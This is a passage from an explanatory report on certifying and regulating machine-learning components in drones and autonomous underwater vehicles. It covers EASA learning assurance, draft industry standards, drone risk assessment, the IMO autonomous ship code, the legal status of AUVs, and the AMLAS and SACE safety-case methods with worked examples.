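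The developer begins by defining the detector's operational design domain. It might list the heights from which the camera will view the ground, the angle of the sun, the weather, the season, the kinds of surface and the objects on or above them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for defining the domain and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting domain was more detailed than others that engineers had defined for the same use. Detail makes gaps easier to see, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Even a very detailed domain will omit overhead cables if nobody at the drone's developer thinks of them.

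Each entry in the domain then becomes a requirement on the data. If the developer describes the domain with six conditions and divides each into four ranges, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. A hundred images of each would make 409,600 images. Some combinations never occur and others matter far more than their frequency suggests, so a developer would spread the images unevenly and justify the choice. Even so, the 120 frames behind the See&Say drop-zone results could cover very little of such a domain.

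EASA lists the correctness, completeness and representativeness of data among the main problems its guidance addresses. A complete set includes every condition in the domain, while a representative one has them in realistic proportions. A developer may need a separate set for each, because a set with realistic proportions would contain almost no cables. Correctness depends largely on the labels, and if another AI model labels the images, it depends partly on that model. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Spot-checking one label in fifty would not meet that condition.

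Before training, the developer divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that is not used during development. The images have to be divided by place or by flight, because if neighbouring frames of the same garden are in both the training and test sets, the detector can score well by memorising the garden.

The developer must plan the training and document the network's structure, the starting conditions, the rule for stopping and the loss function, which is the formula that penalises errors during training. An inspector should examine the loss function, because if it penalises a rejected lawn as heavily as a missed cable, training will treat the two errors as equally bad, although one delays the customer by a few minutes and the other could result in someone losing an eye. The developer also has to balance bias against variance.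 A network that is too simple makes the same errors whatever data it is trained on, and one that is too flexible learns chance patterns in its training set.

The developer then verifies the trained model on the test set, checking both its error and its generalisation, meaning how closely performance on unseen data matches performance on the training data. Robustness tests add slight blur, glare or a small shift to the images and check that the answer holds. Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of Daedalean, told Alex Scerri in an interview that the company verifies the algorithm on a separate dataset, locks it and loads it into the avionics, so that nothing changes in flight. He called the result deterministic. Determinism makes the component easier to test because the same image always produces the same answer, but that answer can be consistently wrong.

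In the second descent, the developer fits the model on the drone's small computer, which may mean rounding its weights to 8 bits, leaving 256 possible values for each, or removing parts of the network. Either step can change a borderline pixel's classification from unsafe to safe, so the developer repeats the verification on the installed version and the actual processor.

Someone independent of the team then reviews the data and the learning process to check that the images met their requirements, that no test images were used in training, and that the team didn't narrow the domain without saying so after poor results in snow. The last stage is to check the installed system against the requirements for the whole detector.

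Learning assurance closes a gap. In the toy example, developers would have to check whether the data included ponds before anyone looked at the code. But learning assurance mostly produces evidence about what the developer did. It also shares the older levels' weakness of basing confidence on rigour without measuring how often the product fails. EASA states that the Concept Paper, which sets out these objectives, is not definitive and does not guarantee approval for a product that follows it.

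### EASA's levels of AI and its unfinished rules

EASA also classifies AI systems into four levels by the role they leave to people. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, and each system has both. At level 0, AI collects and analyses information without any link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person who decides. At level 2, it makes decisions or acts itself while a person oversees it. At level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

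The same landing detector could belong at several of these levels, depending on how it is used. If it outlines clear ground on a remote pilot's screen, it is at level 1. If the drone chooses the spot while the pilot watches and can reject it, the detector is at level 2. A company that flies thousands of parcels a day will not have a pilot watching each descent, so its detector belongs at level 3.

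That has left drones like the one in the example at the edge of the guidance. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers only levels 1 and 2 and only machine learning. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent, as well as symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not fit easily into the process described above, because a network that learns by trial and reward has no fixed set of labelled images. It generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so someone who wants to check the data has to check the simulator and the reward.

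None of this is binding yet. In the meantime, EASA approves individual products through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for features existing rules do not cover. EASA said in its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA invited comments from both crewed and uncrewed aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to AI that helps a person or shares a task with one, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September.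 A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to carry the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation, but EASA had not published it by September either. The drone company therefore has draft guidance for level 3 but no proposed specifications.

The timing is partly due to the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and sets duties for high-risk AI systems across the economy. The Act affects aviation mostly indirectly, because its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to the products listed in Annex I, Section B, which include uncrewed aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the Commission to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it writes aviation rules about AI in safety components. That section covers risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping,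 information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A drone maker therefore meets these duties as aviation requirements, and EASA decides what satisfies them, rather than a general AI regulator. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section and hopes the framework will later serve parts of aviation that Article 108 does not cover. Under this arrangement, one detector does not need two sets of approvals, but the Act's requirements will have little practical effect on the drone's design until the aviation rules are final.

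### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually state objectives and accept an industry standard as one way to meet them. DO-178C is one such standard for ordinary software. For learned components, a joint committee of the engineering standards body SAE International and its European counterpart for aviation electronics, EUROCAE, has been working on a document, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019.

The draft that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025 applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. It allows nothing above DAL C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

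The draft's central idea is the machine learning constituent, defined as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. For the landing detector, this would include the network and the steps that resize the camera image and convert the output into a map of unsafe ground. Developers would apply the new objectives inside that boundary and the existing standards everywhere else. This sensibly limits how much of the process is new, but it makes the developer's choice of boundary important. In the See&Say design, for example, the threshold of 0.95 could fall outside the constituent as conventional code, although its effect depends entirely on what errors the network makes.

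SAE International and EUROCAE say that safety in machine learning is synonymous with meeting performance thresholds and accepting error. They also say that an installed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are in tension, because a detector can meet its threshold and qualify as correct while still missing one hazard in a thousand. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many misses are acceptable, and the standard cannot decide that for a particular street.

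Level C is often enough for a pilot's warning display, but the limit is an obstacle for drones, because a 37 kg aircraft can kill someone on the ground. If an authority grades that outcome as hazardous or worse, and a failure of the detector alone can lead to it, the draft gives the developer no way to get the detector approved. The usual solution is to add an independent part that can stop the failure, so that safety depends less on the detector.

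SAE International and EUROCAE have given different publication dates for ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The same page gives June 2027 for supporting information, for use cases and for a report on reinforcement learning. Separate reports on human factors and information security were also in draft, so a developer with the finished standard would still need other guidance on both.

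### The American roadmap

The FAA has published less detail than EASA. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but has no equivalent of EASA's W-shaped process. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to start with learned AI in low-risk uses, build experience there and rely on industry standards where it can. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and operate a system remain responsible for it.

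For a drone maker, the two approaches probably differ less in practice than they do in page count. Both authorities have been working through individual projects, want models frozen before flight, and contribute to the same industry standard. Under EASA's approach, developers learn earlier what evidence to collect. The FAA can change course more easily if the first projects show that some of that evidence is useless, but its approach leaves developers guessing what to collect.

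### Approval by operation

Most drones have never gone through this kind of software certification, because authorities often approve the flight instead, based on its risks. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the main method used outside the United States, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which starts by considering who could be hurt.

The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the density of people below. Certain measures lower this class. The operator then finds an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two classes into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which determines how much evidence the operator must provide on matters such as training, maintenance and design.

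A drone less than 3 m across that flies no faster than 35 m/s has a ground risk class of 3 over farmland with fewer than five people per square kilometre. With air risk class b, that gives SAIL II. Over a suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone starts at class 6. If the operator gets one point of credit because most people are indoors, the class falls to 5, which gives SAIL IV with air risk class b or c. In the European Union, a declaration is largely enough for the design at SAIL II, but EASA examines the design at SAIL IV. SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, which is full approval of the design. The model behind SORA allows roughly one loss of control per 100 flight hours at SAIL II and one per 10,000 at SAIL IV, both far more than one in a billion.

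The landing detector is the same in both places. SORA has no separate scale for learned components, so the operator could fly it over the farm with almost no learning assurance. That is defensible when the worst likely outcome is a broken drone in a field, but safety then depends heavily on the population estimate being right and the drone staying where the operator said it would.

The United States has so far relied on case-by-case exemptions for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, including Amazon's at Tolleson. A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace these exemptions with a standing framework. Manufacturers would declare that a drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to finish the rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December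 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final rule had been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since 10 July 2026.

The FAA's disputed right-of-way proposal would affect how much drones depend on learned vision. Drones would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft, but they would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and any crewed aircraft in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). A radio receiver can detect the broadcasts, so over much of the country a drone might not need a camera to meet its duty to yield. Over a dense city, it would need some way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, and a learned detector is an obvious candidate. Many commenters objected that rules that vary from place to place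 would confuse pilots. The pilot of a helicopter without a transmitter would also have to see and avoid a drone that is hard to see.

Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in July that the final rule would closely follow the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He said officials had taken extra time to avoid tying the rule to particular technologies. A rule that names no technology can allow a learned detector as easily as a radar, but the accepted standards must then specify what evidence the detector needs. The standard written for that purpose was still a draft in October.

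### What authorities have approved

For years, Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and warn the pilot, was expected to be the first learned component approved. An old plan on Daedalean's website shows level C certification in 2023 and an upgrade in 2024 to level B, for direct control of an aircraft during an emergency landing. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits for the level C product, and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

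The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. In its press release, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technologies "certified, safety-critical" but names no authority, product or date of approval, so the phrase is weak evidence that the detector was certified.

Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, appears to be the first to have had a learned component approved, in a system that warns pilots when an airliner may run off the end of the runway. ANAC (2025), Brazil's aviation authority, announced on 29 December 2025 that it had issued a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, when it approved this system. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported in July that EASA had approved the system for the E2 after ANAC did. These decisions are consistent with *EASA Closes In On First AI System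 Certifications*, in which Dubois expected runway warnings to be approved before traffic detection.

It is less clear how much of the Embraer system is learned. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as an "energy-based" system that calculates landing performance in real time, which could be ordinary physics. The system probably has a learned part, since ANAC wrote a condition for neural networks to approve it. That part's task and design assurance level are uncertain, though a warning to two pilots who are still flying the aircraft would normally be level C or below.

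Such a warning is at level 1 on EASA's AI scale, because the crew decides what to do. A drone that picks its own landing spot has no crew to overrule a bad choice. Daedalean's plan for direct control during an emergency landing was closer to that case, and at level B it would exceed the limit of the draft standard.

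## Which rules apply to an autonomous vehicle under water?

The closest marine equivalent to the aviation rules is a code for cargo ships, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026 after nearly a decade of negotiation. The code does not cover the pipeline AUV, so the AUV's owner has to rely on national law, private standards and older treaties that may not apply.

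### A code for cargo ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships on which software, or a person ashore, handles functions that the crew would otherwise perform. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It is goal-based: it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the builder to propose how. The navigation chapter, for example, calls for a means of avoiding collisions that follows the existing collision regulations. Changes of course or speed should be timely, follow from a risk assessment and not create another intolerable risk. The chapter does not specify the range at which the ship must detect a fishing boat. The builder has to agree such criteria with the flag state, the country that registers the ship, and the benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. This approach suits technology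 that changes quickly, but two flag states could accept very different evidence for the same detector.

Approval starts with the concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship will do, where, and with what human involvement. After a risk assessment, the builder writes a test plan that covers unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states. Simulation can support full-scale trials but cannot replace them. The Code has no chapter on machine learning, but its software chapter calls for a defined operational design domain, testing throughout the software's life, explainable decisions and auditable data sources. Unlike EASA's draft guidance, it does not call for complete and representative training data.

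A human master, who may work ashore unless there are people on board, is responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft that this requirement seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and she doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under the Code. The adopted text describes autonomous equipment as able to determine its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". Equipment can do that while a master stands ready to take over, so the text partly answers her objection, though the objection is stronger where nobody can intervene.

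A submerged AUV is in that position. Under the Code, remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and an override should give them control immediately. The pipeline AUV's acoustic link is too slow for an operator to see a problem and step in. The Code also says that a ship should enter a fallback state, when necessary, if its connection fails, but an AUV loses contact routinely. Extending the Code to AUVs would therefore mean rewriting its rules on human control.

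The Code does not mention submersibles or any other underwater craft. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Gross tonnage measures enclosed volume, and 500 is about 1,900 cubic metres. A torpedo-shaped AUV 7 m long and 70 cm across encloses less than 3 cubic metres. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, but these are still surface ships. The Code also excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so many naval and research vehicles would remain outside it even if IMO added underwater craft.

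IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, an experience-building phase will collect data from ships that use the voluntary version. IMO's safety committee was due to set up a working group on that phase in December 2026. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest possible date and notes that the committee may revisit it. The committee can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. The published plan does not include extending the code to AUVs.

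### Is an AUV a vessel?

Most older treaties apply to an AUV only if it counts as a ship or vessel. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets out what states may do in different parts of the sea, uses both words without defining them. A ship has rights of navigation in other states' waters, and on the high seas only its flag state normally has jurisdiction over it. It must also meet rules on construction, manning and collision avoidance that assume a crew. An AUV that is not a ship is exempt from those rules but may also lack a ship's rights.

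The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, define a vessel as any water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The pipeline AUV may not meet this definition, because it carries sensors rather than passengers or cargo and works under the water. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, expressly includes submersibles in its definition of a ship and does not mention transport. MARPOL could therefore apply to the AUV even if the COLREGs do not.

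Lawyers disagree about how to resolve this. In *Beneath the Waves* (2019), the law firm HFW considers an AUV unlikely to be a ship under English law or most international conventions, and thinks the COLREGs are unlikely to apply. HFW says the Society for Underwater Technology agrees, but HFW is the society's legal adviser, so the two opinions are not independent.

Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, argue that UNCLOS lets the flag state decide whether an unmanned craft is a ship. Article 91 lets each state set the conditions for granting its nationality to ships, and they suggest that being a ship is one of those conditions. On their reading, other states would have to accept the flag state's decision. They answer the objection that the negotiators of UNCLOS, which dates from 1982, could not have meant to give navigation rights to machines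 that nobody yet used by arguing that a treaty's general terms can take on new meanings. In 2009, for example, the International Court of Justice held that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty now included tourism. That case supports reading "ship" broadly enough to include new kinds of craft, but it gives weaker support for letting one state decide for all the others.

Both views can be correct. If each state decides for itself, a British AUV may not be a ship because English law does not treat it as one, while an identical vehicle from another country may be. *Uncharted Waters Legal Challenges of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (UNSW, 2025) summarises research led by Daiana Seabra Venancio at the University of New South Wales. It reports that some countries treat AUVs as ships, some treat them as vehicles and some exclude them altogether. Venancio proposes an international classification based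 on an AUV's function and level of autonomy, with common rules for registration, but she expects global rules for AUVs to be some time away.

Disputes between governments have not settled the matter either. In December 2016, the Chinese navy took a US Navy underwater vehicle from the water 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The two governments disagreed about its legal status, and China eventually returned it without resolving the point. Indonesia has also seized a Chinese underwater glider. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* notes that China did not seem to protest, although it does when other states detain its fishing vessels. China may have thought the glider was not a ship, or may have preferred not to discuss what the glider was doing there.

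### Submerged, surfacing or adrift

The COLREGs define a vessel by what a craft can do, so an AUV would not stop being a vessel each time it dived. But the collision rules have little relevance to an AUV following a pipe 100 m down, well below any ship's hull. The main legal uncertainty there is whether the AUV is allowed to operate. Veal and colleagues argue that a craft that is not a ship may still operate beyond national jurisdiction, but they find it unclear whether it has any navigation rights in another state's zones.

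The collision rules matter most when the AUV surfaces. Rule 5 requires a vessel to keep a lookout, and Inside Unmanned Systems raises the question of whether an underwater vehicle's cameras and sonar could satisfy it. The pipeline AUV's sensors probably could not, because its detector was trained to recognise pipes and damage rather than hulls. If the AUV is not a vessel, Rule 5 does not require it to keep a lookout, even though it could endanger a small boat above it. Its owner could still be liable for negligence if it surfaced without precautions in a busy shipping lane.

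An AUV adrift with a flat battery cannot keep a lookout or steer. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre must show two red lights at night, but the AUV may have no power for them. A fishing crew that rescues it may be able to claim a reward whether or not the AUV counts as a vessel, because the 1989 Salvage Convention also covers other property. Its legal status matters much more if a foreign navy picks it up, because the owner's government can invoke the protection of a flag only for a ship.

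### Class rules, codes of practice and contracts

Classification societies write technical rules for ships, inspect the ships and certify that they comply. A large cargo ship needs their certificates to trade, but an AUV usually does not. Their rules bind an AUV's builder only if a customer, an insurer or a national authority insists on them. DNV has rules for uncrewed submersibles, and the American society ABS has rules for underwater vehicles. These deal largely with hardware such as pressure hulls and electrical systems, which a surveyor can inspect and test. Lloyd's Register published a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. ABS and the French society Bureau Veritas have also written documents on autonomous functions, but mainly for ships.

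A surveyor can test a hull in a pressure chamber to learn whether it will survive at its rated depth, but no comparably simple test exists for the pipeline detector. DNV's 2023 recommended practice on AI-enabled systems addresses such components more directly. It recommends supporting claims about the whole system, as well as the model inside it, with evidence. For the pipeline AUV, one such claim might be that the detector finds dents above a certain size in water of a stated clarity. The practice is voluntary, so the AUV's developer has to produce that evidence only if a contract or another rule requires it.

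Industry codes of practice have even less formal force. The Society for Underwater Technology has a recommended code for operating AUVs. Operators can ignore it, although a court might treat it as evidence of good practice. The society first published the code around 2000, long before neural networks became the usual way to detect objects in images, so it is more useful for planning a launch than for judging a training set.

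National workboat rules are binding on the craft they cover. The third edition of the UK's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels less than 24 m long. If HFW is right that an AUV is not a ship, the annex probably does not apply. It would also suit the pipeline AUV poorly, because it is written for vessels under a remote operator's control, and the AUV has no operator in control for most of a dive.

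Navies generally regulate their own vehicles. In the UK, the Defence Maritime Regulator oversees the safety of the Ministry of Defence's activities at sea, and the ministry normally expects a safety case. The safety case would have to cover any learned detector that affected safety. A commercial survey company has no duty to produce a safety case unless it is working for the navy.

Insurers impose conditions through their policies. An underwriter who covers the loss of the AUV has good reason to ask about past missions, maintenance and recovery equipment, but less reason to ask how well the detector finds cracks, unless the policy also covers the survey company's liability for a missed defect. Research-vessel operators have similar priorities. They can refuse to launch a vehicle from their ship, and they tend to worry first about lithium batteries, lifting gear and whether they will get the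 vehicle back. Estimates like those that Griffiths and Trembanis collected for Autosub3 help with the last of these, but a mission that produces a wrong inspection report still counts as a success in them if the AUV comes back.

### Approvals for the pipeline AUV in the United Kingdom

Suppose a survey company plans to inspect a gas pipeline in the British part of the North Sea with an AUV launched from a British-registered ship. On HFW's reading, the AUV itself needs no registration or ship safety certificate. The support ship needs its usual certificates, and the company that manages it has to include launch and recovery in its safety procedures. If the work limits the ship's ability to steer clear of others, the ship must show the signals for a vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. These signals warn other crews about the ship but do not show where the AUV will surface.

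If the pipe runs within 500 m of an offshore platform, the survey company has to arrange access with the platform's operator. The operator will probably want to know how the AUV avoids the platform's legs and what happens if the vehicle loses power. The survey company may also need environmental consent for its sonar, depending on the equipment and location. Its customer or insurer may ask for a class certificate.

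The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 come closest to covering the detector. They require the pipeline operator to keep the pipe in good repair, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforces them. An inspector can therefore ask how the pipeline operator knows that the survey would have found serious damage. But the legal duty concerns the pipe, and the regulations do not require anyone to approve the AUV's network before a dive. The contract between the pipeline operator and the survey company may be the only document that specifies how small a dent the detector must find and how often it may miss one.

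## How is a safety case for a learned component built?

The pipeline operator in the British example can ask how the survey company knows that its AUV will not damage the pipe. The usual answer is a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim might be that the AUV will not strike the pipeline during an inspection, and the evidence might be a record of 300 approaches to a dummy pipe without a strike. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here the company would have to explain why approaches to a clean pipe in a tank are relevant to a real one covered in sea anemones.

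A claim about a whole vehicle is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until a specific test or analysis can support each one. They usually draw the result as a tree, often in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a tree for a learned component. The method, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument for developers to fill in. Much of the work on data and training resembles EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS starts from the hazards of one vehicle, and every later requirement must trace back to them.

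### From a hazard to a requirement

Scoping establishes what the vehicle needs from the detector, whatever technology is inside it. The hazard here is that the vehicle strikes the pipeline. It arises whenever the AUV is heading towards the pipe, for example when it first finds the pipe or when the pipe bends across its path. The detector has to report the pipe while there is still room to stop. The distance needed is

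d = vt + v² ÷ (2a) + m,

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the thrusters take effect, a is the deceleration and m is a margin for range errors. Suppose that t is 1 second, a is 0.25 m/s² and m is 1 m. Suppose also that the camera takes five images a second and that the vehicle acts only if the detector finds the pipe in at least three of five consecutive images. The pipe then has to be visible for a full second before the vehicle reaches distance d.

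| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Visibility needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 7 m | 8.5 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 4 m | 5 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m | 2.5 m |

In the La Spezia basin, where visibility was 1 to 3 m, the camera would allow a safe speed of 0.5 m/s on a good day and no safe speed on a bad one, so the AUV would have to rely on sonar. One requirement on the camera could be that, when visibility is at least 5 m and the speed is at most 1 m/s, the detector reports the pipe before the AUV comes within 4 m of it.

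The next step is to decide how often the detector may fail to do this. According to Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developers can ask less of a learned component if a conventional one backs it up, and they should also take account of any human oversight. Nobody can oversee the submerged AUV, but it could carry a simple echo sounder that stops it when something is close ahead. Suppose that the pipeline operator accepts one strike in 10,000 dives, that the AUV heads towards the pipe ten times per dive, and that the echo sounder fails to prevent one strike in 100 when the detector has missed the pipe. If p is the chance that the detector misses the pipe on one approach, then

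10 × p × 0.01 = 0.0001,

so p is 0.001, or one miss in 1,000 approaches.

The evidence for this stage is the hazard analysis and the test record of the echo sounder. The weak point is the assumption that the echo sounder and the detector fail independently. A smooth, angled pipe may be invisible to both the echo sounder and the detector's sonar. If the echo sounder failed in half of the cases where the detector did, the same detector would allow one strike in 200 dives. AMLAS does not set the target of one strike in 10,000 dives, so the pipeline operator or a regulator has to set it.

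In the requirements stage, developers translate this into something they can measure on a model. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car's stop sign detector must find the sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

A detection rate of 96% per image may not be enough for the AUV, because a cloud of silt that hides the pipe in one image will probably hide it in the next four. If misses were independent, the chance of finding the pipe in fewer than three of five images would be about 0.0006, which is within the limit of 0.001. In the worst case, the detector always misses all five images together, so it misses 4% of approaches and the AUV hits the pipe once in 250 dives. The requirement should therefore limit missed approaches, with the rate per image as a supporting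 figure. The requirement for stop signs has the same weakness, because a detector that finds the sign in 95% of images can still miss it in many consecutive images.

Another weak point is the choice of score. Paterson and colleagues translate their three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well the boxes it draws fit the objects. Fit is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. A box half as wide as the pipe has a fit of 0.5, which many benchmarks accept as correct. If the AUV uses that box's width to estimate distance, it will place a pipe 4 m away at 8 m and carry on at full speed. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to check the score against real distances calculated from the images. For the AUV, that check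 has to show that every box that puts the pipe dangerously far from its true position also fails the score.

Developers must also list the conditions in the detector's operational design domain. For the AUV, these would include silt, marine growth, partial burial and the angle of the lamp. Experts in underwater inspection can review the list, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector barely meets the requirements and check whether the vehicle ever hits the pipe.

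### Data, training and verification

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so developers remove the signs that British roads do not have. Developers who use images from a Mediterranean marina to train an AUV for the North Sea have a harder problem, because the water is different and they cannot remove it from the images.

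Completeness is even harder to achieve. Paterson and colleagues require images for every viable combination of conditions but have too few with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. An AUV developer would be tempted to do the same for murky water. If the developer trains and tests the detector on simulated images that omit the lamplight silt scatters back into the camera, it can pass every test and still fail in the sea.

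Balancing a dataset by merging rare classes can also hide poor performance on one of them. Some wildlife warning signs are rare in the German images, so Paterson and colleagues merge them into a single class. If an AUV developer merged valves, flanges and anodes (metal blocks that protect a pipe from corrosion) into "fittings", the dataset would look more balanced. But the detector could miss most anodes and still score well on fittings, and the vehicle can hit an anode that sticks out of the pipe.

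In the model learning stage, developers train many candidate models, log the reason for each decision, and choose between candidates by testing them on a set of internal images. The log and the test results are the evidence. However, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose 50 candidates each have a true detection rate of 95% and the developer tests them on 400 images. If their errors were independent, the best candidate would score about 97.5% on average. The candidates are tested on the same images, so the real effect is likely to be smaller, but the winning score is still biased upward.

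Verification therefore uses images that the development team has never seen. Paterson and colleagues recommend choosing them with an adversarial mindset and including more hard cases than the vehicle would normally meet. For the pipeline detector, these might be a pipe half buried in silt, a pipe covered in growth, and a length of old cable that looks like a pipe. Verifiers can also add artificial haze to clear images until the detector falls below its required score. In an illustrative plot for fog on the road, the score becomes too low when the haze setting passes 0.5. That setting is useful only if someone can convert it into metres of visibility, and real silt drifts in clouds rather than forming an even haze. The best evidence would come from having the vehicle approach a dummy pipe in water of measured clarity, but such trials cost far more than editing images. For some networks, formal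 proofs can supplement the tests.

### Deployment

A verified model can still fail on the vehicle. In the deployment stage, developers list their assumptions about the computer, the sensors and the surroundings, and check each one on the real system. As in EASA's process, they repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own computer. The AUV's list should also include the settings the crew enters before a dive, such as the sensor configuration that misled Autosub3.

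Some assumptions will become false later, as when algae grow on the camera's window. AMLAS therefore includes monitoring the component's performance during operation and checking whether its requirements are still the right ones. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. After the system entered use, its developers had to reopen their hazard analysis because they had not foreseen that it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The AUV's detector could make a similar error by finding the pipe but leaving its protruding valve handle outside the box it draws.

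### An extra-large underwater vehicle

AMLAS covers one component, so the vehicle around it still needs an assurance case. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, report how they built one for a defence demonstrator. The vehicle's designers used model-based engineering, which keeps the design in linked computer models instead of separate documents, and the team used the same approach for the assurance case.

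Linked models are attractive mainly because they let engineers trace the effects of a change. If someone replaces the sonar, engineers can use the models to list every requirement and test that depended on the old one, instead of searching for them in a written safety case. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes tools for this kind of work, and assurance cases that can keep changing while a robot is in service. It notes that developers have historically written assurance cases by hand and that evaluating them is slow. But a linked model helps only with what its builders put into it, so if they left out discarded fishing nets, the safety case will probably leave them out too.

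King and Nair used SACE, York's method for whole autonomous systems, to argue that the autonomy was safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim in two. Developers have to show that the vehicle is sufficiently safe within a defined operating context, and that it remains so when it leaves that context. For the first claim, they analyse the decisions the vehicle can make, identify the situations in which those decisions could cause harm, and write a "safe operating concept" that limits its behaviour. For the second, they have to show that the vehicle recognises the boundary of the context and has a strategy for reducing risk beyond it.

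For the pipeline AUV, the defined context might require visibility of at least 5 m for camera-guided work. If silt cut visibility below that, the vehicle would have to detect this and then perhaps stop and rise clear of the pipe. A safety case that covered only clear water would omit the conditions in which the vehicle is most likely to hit the pipe.

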